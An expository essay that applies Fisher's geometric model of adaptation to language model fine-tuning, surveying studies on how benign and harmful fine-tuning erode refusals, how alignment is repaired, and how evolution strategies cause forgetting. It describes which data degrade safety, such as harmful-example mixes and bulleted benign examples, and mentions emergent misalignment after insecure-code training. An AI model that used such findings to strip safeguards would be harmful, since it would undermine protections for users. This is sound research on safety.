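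Biologists have a procedure that could settle the matter. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) applied 1,000 mutations to each of their simulated networks and recorded how 100 traits changed. They then used principal component analysis, which finds independent patterns of variation, and calculated the effective dimension from the amount of variation in each pattern. Their formula is equivalent to the one for nₑ. They couldn't just count the important patterns because no clear cut-off separated them from the unimportant ones.

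The same procedure would work for a language model, with random weight noise as the mutations and a wide range of behaviour scores as the traits. If k behaviours vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the effective dimension is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ²). For 100 behaviours, with d = 1 and r = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between behaviours | Effective dimension | Chance of improvement |
|---|---|---|
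| 0 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 46% |

Using nₑ in Fisher's formula this way is an approximation, because the odds also depend on which traits the model falls short on. Measurement errors would also have to be small, because independent errors in the scores would look like independent traits and inflate the estimate of nₑ.

### Combining traits into one score

Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on how the score combines the traits. An additive score adds up the shortfalls, so a gain on one trait can fully offset an equal loss on another. Fisher's distance adds up their squares, which gives more weight to large shortfalls. A weakest-link score depends only on the worst trait.

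Suppose that a model falls short by 0.1 on honesty, 0.3 on refusal and 0.2 on helpfulness. The three rules can disagree about the same change, as these examples show (lower is better):

| Shortfalls (honesty, refusal, helpfulness) | Sum | Fisher's distance | Worst trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.374 | 0.30 |
| More helpful, less safe: 0.1, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.35 |
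| Less honest: 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.412 | 0.30 |
| Safer, less honest: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.346 | 0.20 |

Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish developed the weakest-link rule for organisms in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*. Their example is a chain of enzymes in which one slow enzyme limits the output. If each mutation affects only one trait, only a mutation in the worst trait can help, and its benefit stops growing once another trait becomes the worst. Many other mutations are neutral, because a good trait can deteriorate somewhat without becoming the worst.

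If a change affects every trait at once, as in Fisher's model, the odds that it helps depend on how close the other traits are to the worst one. When one trait is clearly the worst, about half of very small random changes help. When ten traits are equally bad, a change helps only if it improves all ten, which happens about once in 1,000 tries however small the change is. Developers who always fix the worst failure first would tend to make the shortfalls more equal, which would make random improvements rarer under this rule.

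Labourel and colleagues expected the weakest-link rule to make complexity more costly than Fisher's model does. Instead, they found the same long-run loss of fitness as in a version of Fisher's model in which fitness falls in a straight line with distance. For a population of effective size N, the average loss is

nb/(N + nb)

Here b measures how strongly each trait is biased towards poor values, and b = 1 means no bias. With no bias and N = 100, the loss is 9% for 10 traits and 50% for 100 traits.

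The two rules agree because under both, halving every trait's shortfall halves the overall shortfall. In n dimensions, the volume of trait combinations within a given shortfall of the optimum therefore grows as the nth power of that shortfall. The same is true of the additive rule. But this result describes populations after very long periods of mutation and selection, and a typical language model has gone through only a few fine-tunes. The odds for a single change matter more for such a model, and those odds differ between the rules.

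The formula also gives a reason to doubt the estimates of 45 and 10 dimensions for the two viruses. It contains only the product nb, so ten traits with b = 10 cause the same loss as 100 unbiased traits. Labourel and colleagues point out that we therefore can't tell complexity from bias by measuring fitness at equilibrium.

For language models, the appropriate rule depends on the measure. An average attack success rate is additive across categories of request. A model that complies with 2% of requests in nine equally large categories and 60% in the tenth averages 7.8%, slightly better than a model that complies with 8% in every category. If attackers can search for a model's weakest category, the weakest-link rule is more realistic, and the second model is much safer. The weakest-link rule also applies when a developer releases a model only if it passes every safety test.

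People's overall ratings of a model's answers probably fall between these two extremes. A rater may accept a slightly less helpful answer because it is more accurate, but reject an answer with instructions for a weapon however good the rest is. Fisher's distance allows small trade-offs and penalises large failures more heavily, so it may suit such ratings better than either.

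## Direction: why fine-tuning is not a random change

Fisher's odds apply to steps in random directions, but fine-tuning follows the slope of a training loss, so its direction depends on the training data. In both cases, a change is an improvement only if the cosine of the angle between it and the line to the optimum exceeds r/(2d), where r is the size of the change and d is the distance to the optimum. Random steps in many dimensions have cosines very close to zero, so even a slight but consistent bias toward or away from the optimum can determine whether a change helps.

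### The effect of a small tilt

With n = 10,000, d = 1 and r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, and a random step would have to land five standard deviations above the average to reach it. Training aimed at safety can reach it easily, because its step only has to point within about 87 degrees of the direction to the optimum.

Suppose a kind of fine-tune has an average cosine of c, with the usual random scatter around it. Its chance of improving the model is then about Φ(c√n − x), where x is the scaled step size (5 in this example).

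| Average cosine c | Angle to the optimum | Chance of improvement | Average change in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 92.9° | practically zero | +0.020 |
| 0 | 90° | 3 in 10 million | +0.010 |
| 0.03 | 88.3° | 2.3% | +0.004 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 50% | 0 |
| 0.07 | 86.0° | 97.7% | −0.004 |
| 0.10 | 84.3° | over 99.9999% | −0.010 |

Making the steps smaller does not solve the problem if they tilt the wrong way. As the step shrinks, the chance of an improvement approaches one half for random steps but Φ(c√n) for tilted ones. With c = −0.03 and n = 10,000 dimensions, even a very small tilted step has only about a 0.13% chance of being an improvement. Fisher's reassuring result about tiny adjustments to a microscope therefore doesn't apply to adjustments that share a harmful tilt.

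A tilt also accumulates over the many small updates of a fine-tune. In the same space, 1,000 random steps of length 0.01 raise the expected squared distance from 1 to 1.1. If each step also has a cosine of −0.05 with the original direction to the optimum, the model drifts 0.5 farther away along that line, and the squared distance rises to about 2.35. With a cosine of +0.05, it falls to about 0.35. The random part of the movement adds about 0.1 to the squared distance in all three cases.

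### Fine-tuning as a random step

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does not move a model in a random direction with respect to safety, even when the training task is unrelated to safety, such as school mathematics. The "null model" they argue against is that the direction is random because such training aims neither to increase safety nor to reduce it.

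The null model treats a fine-tune as a step of length η in a random direction among a model's n weights (here n counts weights, not traits). On average, a random direction puts 1/n of its squared length on each axis. With F again as the Fisher information matrix for the aligned behaviour, the damage formula ½δᵀFδ then gives an expected loss of

η²Tr(F)/(2n)

The trace Tr(F) is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and measures the total curvature. If a model has 3 billion weights and all of its curvature lies in 100 equally steep directions, a random step does on average one 30-millionth as much damage as a step of the same length along one of those directions. If benign fine-tuning acts like a random step, it should be nearly harmless.

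In Fisher's model, this is the average harm of a random step at d = 0, with step size measured by KL divergence. The protection holds only if the total length η is fixed. If every weight instead changes by a typical amount σ, then η² = nσ² and the n cancels, so a model with more weights is no safer unless its average curvature per weight is lower.

### Benign fine-tuning and refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published evidence against this prediction in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned an aligned model on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers. Chen and colleagues report that one pass through the data raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples, repeated five times, raised GPT-3.5's rate far more, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

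Other groups found similar effects with other data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe a study in which training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems made Llama 2 less safe. They also cite a search for the most damaging examples in benign data, which found that these were examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Screening the data for harmful content would miss such examples, because there is nothing unsafe about a bulleted list.

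*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports one of the largest effects of benign data. The researchers aligned a Llama 3.1 base model themselves with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The aligned model complied with none of the harmful requests in their test before fine-tuning, 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 67.9% after 5,000, so nearly all the damage came from the first few updates. Their alignment training may have been much less extensive than a commercial developer's, and the result may be less applicable to released models.

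Misalignment can also develop late in training, after a model has learned most of the task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this in models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make them behave badly on unrelated questions. In 71% of cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment entirely and kept an average of 93% of the task performance. In the other cases, stopping 75% to 87% of the way through the task could still produce an aligned model.

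Some benign fine-tunes do little or no harm. In *AsFT*, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of malicious requests after a low-rank fine-tune on 1,000 clean examples. Replacing 5% of the examples with harmful ones raised this to 16.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 46.8%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left models about as aligned as before. The models had seen the multiple-choice material earlier in training, so this further training may have pushed them in fewer new directions than training on Alpaca would.

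### How a path can bend towards harm

Springer and colleagues reject the null model because of results like these, including a sharp fall in refusals within five training steps. They also cite as evidence against it an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. But the null model predicts that random removal will do little harm, so the evidence contradicts only the assumption that fine-tuning is random.

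The simplest explanation of the damage is that the training gradient already points partly along directions that matter for alignment. Movement in those directions then grows in proportion to the training time t, and the damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious case, in which the gradient starts at right angles to all the sensitive directions. Fine-tuning then looks safe at first, but the gradient changes as the weights move and can turn towards a sensitive direction.

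A model with just two weights can illustrate this. Suppose that u affects the new task, s controls refusals, and both start at zero. Let the training loss be −u − kus. At first, only raising u lowers the loss. Once u has risen, raising s lowers it too, and training starts to move s. After a short time t, u is about t and s is about kt²/2. If moving s does damage of ½λs², the total damage is about

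λk²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 for direct overlap. Springer and colleagues derive this fourth-power law for language models. It applies under their Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts: the curvature of the aligned behaviour is concentrated in a few directions, the initial slope has almost no component along them, and the slope turns towards them at or above a certain rate.

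They conclude that developers cannot protect a model by identifying its sensitive directions once and blocking movement along them. But in the two-weight example, blocking s throughout training would prevent all the damage. Their conclusion requires the sensitive directions to rotate as the weights change, which they consider likely. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) provides some indirect support. It cites two earlier studies in which freezing the weights most important for safety did not keep a model aligned, though freezing may also have failed because the studies missed some of the important weights.

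The fourth-power law is less secure than the general idea of a bending path. The formula ½δᵀFδ omits terms that depend on the cube of the weight change, and the weight change grows in proportion to t. These terms can therefore be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, and the printed proof doesn't rule out that they cancel the predicted damage. The two-weight example avoids this problem only because its damage is exactly quadratic.

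A fourth-power curve also starts flatter than a quadratic one. The late misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* would fit a path that begins safely and then bends into sensitive directions. The collapse after 100 examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks* looks more like direct overlap with those directions. Neither study tracked movement along sensitive directions during training, which researchers would need to do to tell the two explanations apart.

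*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* provides some separate evidence that curvature matters. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then resumed training on its original kind of data. They split each step's effect on the fine-tuned behaviour into a part due to slope and a part due to curvature, which correspond to −2dr cos θ and r² in Fisher's formula for the change in squared distance. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning data had been more concentrated, and the curvature was sharp along the direction in which the resumed training moved the model. These results support only part of Springer and colleagues' account, because they concern the curvature of the behaviour that the model is losing, while the bending in that account depends on the curvature of the new task.

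### The assumption of an optimal starting model

Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model is already optimal, so its output probabilities exactly match the target for every alignment skill. In Fisher's terms, d is zero. They call this assumption idealised and relax it in an appendix, where they require only that any small change δ does damage of at least ½δᵀFδ minus a term that depends on the cube of the length of δ.

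The weaker version still leaves the model at a local optimum. If the model could improve steadily in some direction, a small enough step that way would make the damage negative, which the requirement rules out. Springer and colleagues' claim that degradation is inevitable therefore follows partly from the starting point they chose. A model that still falls short of its target can improve in some directions, and a fine-tuning path could bend towards one of them.

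The assumption matters less for a model that is very close to its optimum. When the distance d is much smaller than the step size r, r/(2d) is more than 1, so no direction can satisfy the cosine condition. Direction then affects only the amount of damage.

### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on seven datasets, once with low-rank updates and once with full updates. Most datasets had 100 examples. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 averaged 1.24 and Llama 3.2 averaged 1.11.

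| Training data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, low-rank | Llama 3.2, full | Llama 3.2, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, examples chosen to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
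| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Harmfulness rose in 26 of the 28 fine-tunes in Springer and colleagues' figures, although they state that it rose in all of them. The two exceptions, both low-rank fine-tunes of Llama 3.2, scored 1.10, practically the same as before. If each fine-tune were independent and equally likely to raise or lower harmfulness, 26 or more rises would occur about once in 660,000 tries. But both models started so close to the minimum score of 1 that they had almost no room to improve. The uneven size of the damage is better evidence that direction matters. Fine-tuning on school mathematics harmed Qwen3 more than fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples did, while it hardly affected Llama 3.2.

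The experiments test whether damage follows the sensitive directions. They don't test the fourth-power law, because they did not include random changes of the same size and measured harmfulness only after training. Springer and colleagues estimated F for each block of weights from 100 safe answers, after compressing the block to 4,096 numbers. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with nonzero curvature.

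They then calculated an "overlap score", δᵀFδ, from each fine-tune's weight change. This score is twice the damage the quadratic formula predicts. Among the full fine-tunes, it was clearly higher for openly harmful answers and for the two kinds of bad advice than for the benign datasets. It did not distinguish the Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety from the benign datasets, even though full fine-tuning on those examples raised Llama 3.2's harmfulness to 3.70.

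For low-rank fine-tunes, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that low-rank training introduces new dominant directions that the original F does not cover, or that the bending of the path matters more when an update has to be low-rank. Because low-rank training is popular, this greatly limits the score's practical use.

The score also depends on the size of the weight change as well as its direction, because doubling the change in any direction quadruples the score. Dividing the score by the squared length of the change would remove the effect of size. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it requires the weight change, so a developer can compute it only after training. The developer could still use it to screen a fine-tuned model before release.

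### Trained and random changes of equal length

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of direction separately from size in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They took the weight change from each of three fine-tunes, rescaled it to the same length as their random noise, and measured the model's scores at increasing distances along it. They also searched for the worst change of that length.

| Direction | Result |
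|---|---|
| Random | Safety stays the same until the edge of the basin |
| Official long-context version, trained on data like the original | Close to random |
| Alpaca | Narrower and steeper than random |
| Ten steps on harmful requests | Safety collapses quickly, other abilities remain intact |
| Worst case | All abilities collapse almost at once |

When the changes were equal in length, the outcome still depended on the training data, which directly contradicts the null model. The difference between the first two fine-tunes also helps explain why some benign training is harmless. Training on data that resemble what the model has already learned is less likely to move it in a damaging direction. However, the test covers only one fine-tune of each kind on a single model.

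They also calculated, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave the model's safety unchanged at a certain noise level. This helps predict the effect of random noise but is of little use for predicting the effect of fine-tuning, because the direction of a fine-tuning change isn't random. Even if only one direction in a billion were harmful, the training data could move the model in that direction.

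A theorem in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that copies of a model with noise of σ per weight refuse harmful requests 90% of the time on average. After a fine-tune that moves the weights by a distance L in any direction, noisy copies of the new model must still refuse at least

Φ(1.28 − L/σ)

of the time. For Qwen2.5, σ is 0.003. The guarantee is therefore 61% for a fine-tune of length 0.003 and 24% for one of length 0.006. At a length of 0.03, it is practically zero.

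Yet random noise can move the same model about 251 units before it reaches the edge of the basin. That is about 84,000 times farther than 0.003, and this factor is roughly the square root of 7 billion, the number of dimensions. A random step spreads its length over all the dimensions, so a step of 251 units moves the model only about 0.003 along its most sensitive direction. A fine-tune can move the model entirely along that direction. The theorem covers the worst case, and most fine-tunes will fall far short of it.

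Chen and colleagues conjecture that random noise does at least as much damage as benign fine-tuning, because benign fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. In their own Alpaca scan, however, the model was more sensitive to the fine-tuning direction than to random noise of the same length, so the conjecture can hold only if the noise is larger than the fine-tuning change. To support the conjecture, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch in several ways and found that those more resistant to noise also lost less of their ability when fine-tuned. These models had no safety training, so the experiment tests the conjecture only for general ability.

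### Directions that preserve safety

*AsFT* compares two directions produced by training. For Llama 2, it defines the alignment direction as the weights of the aligned chat model minus those of the unaligned base model. It obtains a harmful direction by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a much longer distance along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. The paper calls this safe region a "narrow safety basin".

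The result in *AsFT* is better read as showing that a few directions at right angles to the alignment direction are dangerous and most are not. *AsFT* concludes that movement at right angles is what endangers safety, but it scans only one such direction, which the researchers chose because it was harmful. Random directions are also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2 stayed safe under moderate random noise.

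The reported cosines don't establish that the harmful directions have special structure. These directions had an average cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random ones, and the researchers take the smaller value as a sign of such structure. For truly random directions in the space of 7 billion weights, a typical cosine would be about 0.00001. So either the random directions in the comparison had some structure of their own, or the researchers calculated the cosines in a much smaller space.

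Their training method, which penalizes movement away from the alignment direction, did reduce unsafe answers, from 46.8% to 6.0% when 20% of the training examples were harmful. Accuracy on the new task fell by only one percentage point. The penalty also limits how far the weights can move, which may explain part of the benefit.

### A pull back towards earlier behaviour

If benign fine-tuning tends to damage alignment, its direction must have something in common across tasks. In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed that it points back towards the model's behaviour before alignment, a tendency they called elasticity. As Bach and colleagues explain, they argue that pretraining influences the model more strongly than alignment does because it uses far more data. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models reached a lower loss when trained to undo their alignment than when trained to become aligned.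 Models trained on more alignment data started out better but deteriorated faster under harmful fine-tuning.

Poppi and Lukas developed a similar idea in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026). They used a model's training history to define a reversion direction, which points from its aligned state back towards the behaviour that earlier and larger training phases created. They measured how harmless fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity. In their main experiments, the shift had a cosine of 0.43 with the reversion direction after the first update and 0.65 after 20 updates. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, the rate of harmful answers after 100 updates was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss of performance on the new task. They do not claim that this is the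 only direction that affects safety.

A cosine of 0.43 is very large for Fisher's model. If the reversion direction pointed exactly away from the optimum in a space of 100 dimensions, an average cosine of that size would shift steps more than four standard deviations toward harm, and almost none would help. But Poppi and Lukas measured internal activity, and nobody has shown how their direction relates to the optimum in trait space. Harmful answers remained after they blocked that direction, so reversion does not account for all of the damage.

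The pull does not always appear either. *Alignment Pretraining* looked directly for elasticity during its benign fine-tunes, but the models did not return to the level of alignment they had at the end of pretraining.

A model can also return to earlier behaviour without its weights returning to their earlier values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to change its behaviour and then fine-tuned it. Across 20 runs, fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit and 0.09% on average. It still disturbed the edited direction more than a random one, and the disturbance was mostly at right angles to the original weights. If safety training behaves like these edits, a model could stop refusing while keeping most of the weight change that made it refuse.

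### Repairing damaged alignment

The cosine condition also implies that a change aimed at safety should succeed where a random one would almost certainly fail. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested such a change on models that fine-tuning had made more harmful. They changed the weights they had identified as most relevant to alignment, and in most cases this returned the rate of harmful answers to its original level.

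The exceptions were two sizes of Llama 2, for which the repair came close to the original level but in several cases did not reach it. Both had produced no harmful answers before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues explain that restoring perfect behaviour requires identifying the relevant weights more completely. In Fisher's model, the last part of a repair similarly requires smaller steps or better aim, because the required cosine r/(2d) rises as d shrinks. A step of 0.1 needs a cosine of only 0.05 at a distance of 1, but 0.5 at a distance of 0.1, which means pointing within 60 degrees of the optimum.

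Damaged alignment may also be easier to restore than to create. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models which had lost their safe behaviour through fine-tuning regained it from alignment data much faster than they had first learned it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* offers a possible reason. Fine-tuned models keep much of the geometry of their original response to harmful content, so the safe behaviour seems to have shifted to less influential weights instead of disappearing. A correction guided by this geometry reduced harmful answers and preserved the model's new skills.

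### Shared directions across model families

Directed change is also visible across publicly available models. Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that siblings were more alike than parent and child. They also tracked which traits changed from one generation to the next and in which direction.

Licences differed in 15% of the roughly 320,000 parent–child pairs with a recorded licence. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences to best match the changes, and 84% of the changes followed that ordering, generally from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones. The listed task, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks. If changes in both directions were equally common, even the best ordering would match little more than half of the changes.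 Models also drifted towards supporting only English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

These changes are fast as well as directed. A model's listed task changes at a rate of 23% per generation of fine-tuning, so if the changes were independent, only about a quarter of lineages would keep the same task through five generations. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits drive the trends, and automatically generated documentation is a sign that shared software also influences them.

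None of these traits measures safety, and a licence can change without any change in the weights. But the same pressures could affect behaviour, because many developers fine-tune popular models with the same tools and similar datasets. If a widely used dataset moves models slightly away from their alignment target, every fine-tune that uses it will tend to move them in that direction, and the losses will add up along a lineage instead of averaging out.

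## Selecting random changes on one task

Selection can give training a direction, as following a gradient does. Someone can make many random changes to a model, test each one on a task and keep the best. Natural selection acts similarly on mutations, and biologists have worked out which sizes of mutation are most likely to spread.

### Which mutations spread

A beneficial mutation starts in a single individual, which may leave no descendants for reasons unrelated to the mutation. According to *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr, 2002), a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population each time it appears. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time.

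Kimura combined this with Fisher's geometry. Very small mutations help almost half the time, but their benefit is so small that chance usually eliminates them. Large ones would spread more easily but seldom help. If every size of mutation is equally common and the benefit is proportional to the fall in squared distance, mutations of scaled size x spread at a rate proportional to

x[φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x))]

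where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve. The rate peaks at about x = 0.61, where 27% of mutations help. It is only a third as high at x = 0.1, where 46% help, and a sixth as high at x = 2. In 100 dimensions with d = 1, the mutations that contribute most have a length of about 0.12.

Orr followed the whole sequence of mutations that carries a population to its optimum. The average size of the mutations falls by a nearly constant proportion at each step, and their sizes are roughly exponentially distributed, with many small mutations and a few large ones. The largest is bigger than either Fisher's or Kimura's analysis suggested. The exponential pattern hardly depends on the number of traits or on the sizes of new mutations, but Orr warns that a model with independent, equally affected traits "cannot be taken literally".

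Orr also found that complex organisms adapt more slowly, which he called the cost of complexity. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports his result that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. The rate depends on a mutation's chance of spreading times the fitness it adds. Both are proportional to the mutation's benefit, so the rate depends on the benefit squared. Benefits scale with 2dr/√n, so squaring them gives the factor 1/n. Extra traits also make helpful mutations rarer. With d = 1 and r = 0.1, going from 100 traits to 400 slows adaptation about elevenfold.

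Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, tested whether the cost disappears if each mutation affects only one group of traits. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that the cost remains, but that this modularity speeds up adaptation when a single trait is far from its best value. A later study of yeast, worms and mice challenged the assumption that every mutation affects every trait (universal pleiotropy). According to Jones's *On the Origin of Complexity*, the study found that most mutations affected few traits, and that genes that influenced more traits had larger effects on each. It concluded that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest.

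### The side effect on other traits

Natural selection acts on fitness, which depends on all of an organism's traits. A developer who selects on one task ignores every trait that the task doesn't measure.

Suppose that a random change of typical length r shifts each of n traits independently, with a standard deviation of r/√n. The developer tries N changes and keeps the one that moves a chosen trait farthest towards its optimum. Their choice contains no information about the other traits, which still move at random. Together, those traits gain an average of

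r²(n − 1)/n

in squared distance, almost as much as all the traits would gain without selection.

With n = 100 and r = 0.1, each trait's standard deviation is 0.01. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen trait moves about 0.032 towards its optimum. The other 99 add 0.0099 to the squared distance. If the chosen trait begins a distance a from its optimum, the total squared distance changes by

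0.0099 + 0.032² − 2 × 0.032 × a

This is negative only if a is more than about 0.17. (If all changes had the same length, the threshold would be about 0.16.) At a = 0.1, the selected change improves the task score but leaves the model farther from its overall optimum.

Trying more changes helps surprisingly little:

| Changes tried | Movement of the chosen trait | Starting distance above which the model improves overall |
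|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The number of traits matters much more. With 10,000 traits and the same r, the best of 1,000 changes improves the model overall only if the chosen trait started more than about 1.5 from its optimum.

When the selection is repeated, the task score keeps improving after the model as a whole has started to move away from its optimum. Suppose the chosen trait starts 0.5 from its optimum and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 changes in every round. The trait reaches its optimum after about 15 rounds, but the model as a whole is closest to its optimum after about 11. If the developer continues, after about 25 rounds the model is farther from its overall optimum than it was at the start, even though its task score is nearly perfect. A developer who accepts only changes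 that beat the current model would stop much sooner.

The calculation assumes that the traits vary independently. If changes to refusal have a correlation of 0.3 with changes to the chosen trait, selection also moves refusal by about 0.15 over the 15 rounds, compared with a typical random movement of 0.04. The sign of the correlation determines whether this makes the model safer. Gan and Isola found narrow specialists among noisy copies, which suggests that many skills do not improve together.

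Averaging the changes, weighted by their scores, has a much smaller side effect than keeping only the best one. If the score depends only on the chosen trait, a weighted average of 1,000 changes can move that trait by the same 0.032 while adding about 0.0001 to the squared distance in the other traits, roughly a hundredth of what the best single change adds. With 30 changes, averaging reduces the side effect about sevenfold.

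### How far evolution strategies move a model

Evolution strategies use this kind of average, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* was the first to apply them to all the weights of models with billions of parameters. The usual 30 or so noisy copies per round are too few to cancel the noise in the billions of directions that hardly affect the task.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculated how far this leftover noise carries a model. If the weights have no effect on the score, each update is a random step, and after T updates with N copies each, the expected squared distance from the original weights is

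α²TP/N

where P is the number of weights and α is the step size. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, 30 copies and α = 0.00075. The formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so the model moved almost exactly as far as it would have if the scores had been meaningless.

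For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each problem, then follows the gradient to make the better ones more likely. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth, yet the two methods reached similar accuracy on the tasks.

Hoy and colleagues also used the speed of the drift to estimate how many dimensions behave as if they were flat. They estimated 96% of the weights for Qwen3 and 102% for Llama 3.2. The second figure exceeds 100% because Llama 3.2 drifted slightly faster than a pure random walk would.

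Irrelevant movement also affects versions of the method that use less memory. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) analyses one that does this with low-rank noise. For a single block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, its formula implies that with 30 independent directions, the squared error in the estimated slope is about 560,000 times the squared slope. Rank-one noise makes this error only 0.098% larger than ordinary noise does, so it loses almost no accuracy but doesn't reduce the irrelevant movement.

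Most of this movement also seems unnecessary for the task. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models and then reversed all the small weight changes, which made up 78% to 93% of the total. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly the same. But a weight change that is irrelevant to one task can still affect another, so other abilities need separate tests.

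### Effects on other abilities

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 200 Countdown problems, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO. They also tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of commonsense reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy came close to its maximum after about 200 updates. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

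The one-trait calculation predicts a continuing decline in other abilities after the task score has levelled off. Once the chosen trait is near its optimum, further updates bring little benefit, but the other traits continue to drift. The result from Abdi and colleagues is still narrow, since they tested forgetting with one model, one training task and one other ability.

Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern over their four tasks:

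| Test | Original Qwen3 | After evolution strategies | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Training on later tasks with evolution strategies also reduced accuracy on earlier ones. Llama 3.2's Countdown accuracy rose to 37.4% when it trained on that task, then fell to 20.3% after it trained on the other three. With GRPO, it rose to 37.8% and then to 40.3% after the other three. Tripling the number of evolution-strategy updates per task raised Qwen3's accuracy on each task alone but made it lose much more accuracy on earlier tasks.

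The output probabilities show a similar side effect. With evolution strategies, Qwen3's average KL divergence on tasks it was not training on was 53% as large as on the training task, compared with 23% for GRPO. These figures varied a lot between the three runs. On Countdown itself, evolution strategies changed the outputs less than GRPO did (0.21 against 0.38), despite moving the weights 87 times as far. Weight distance is therefore a particularly bad measure of Fisher's r when comparing the two methods.

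Distance also seems to explain the damage better than direction does. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model along the direction that evolution strategies had produced, its general abilities declined much as they did along random directions. The GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the model only a tiny fraction as far.

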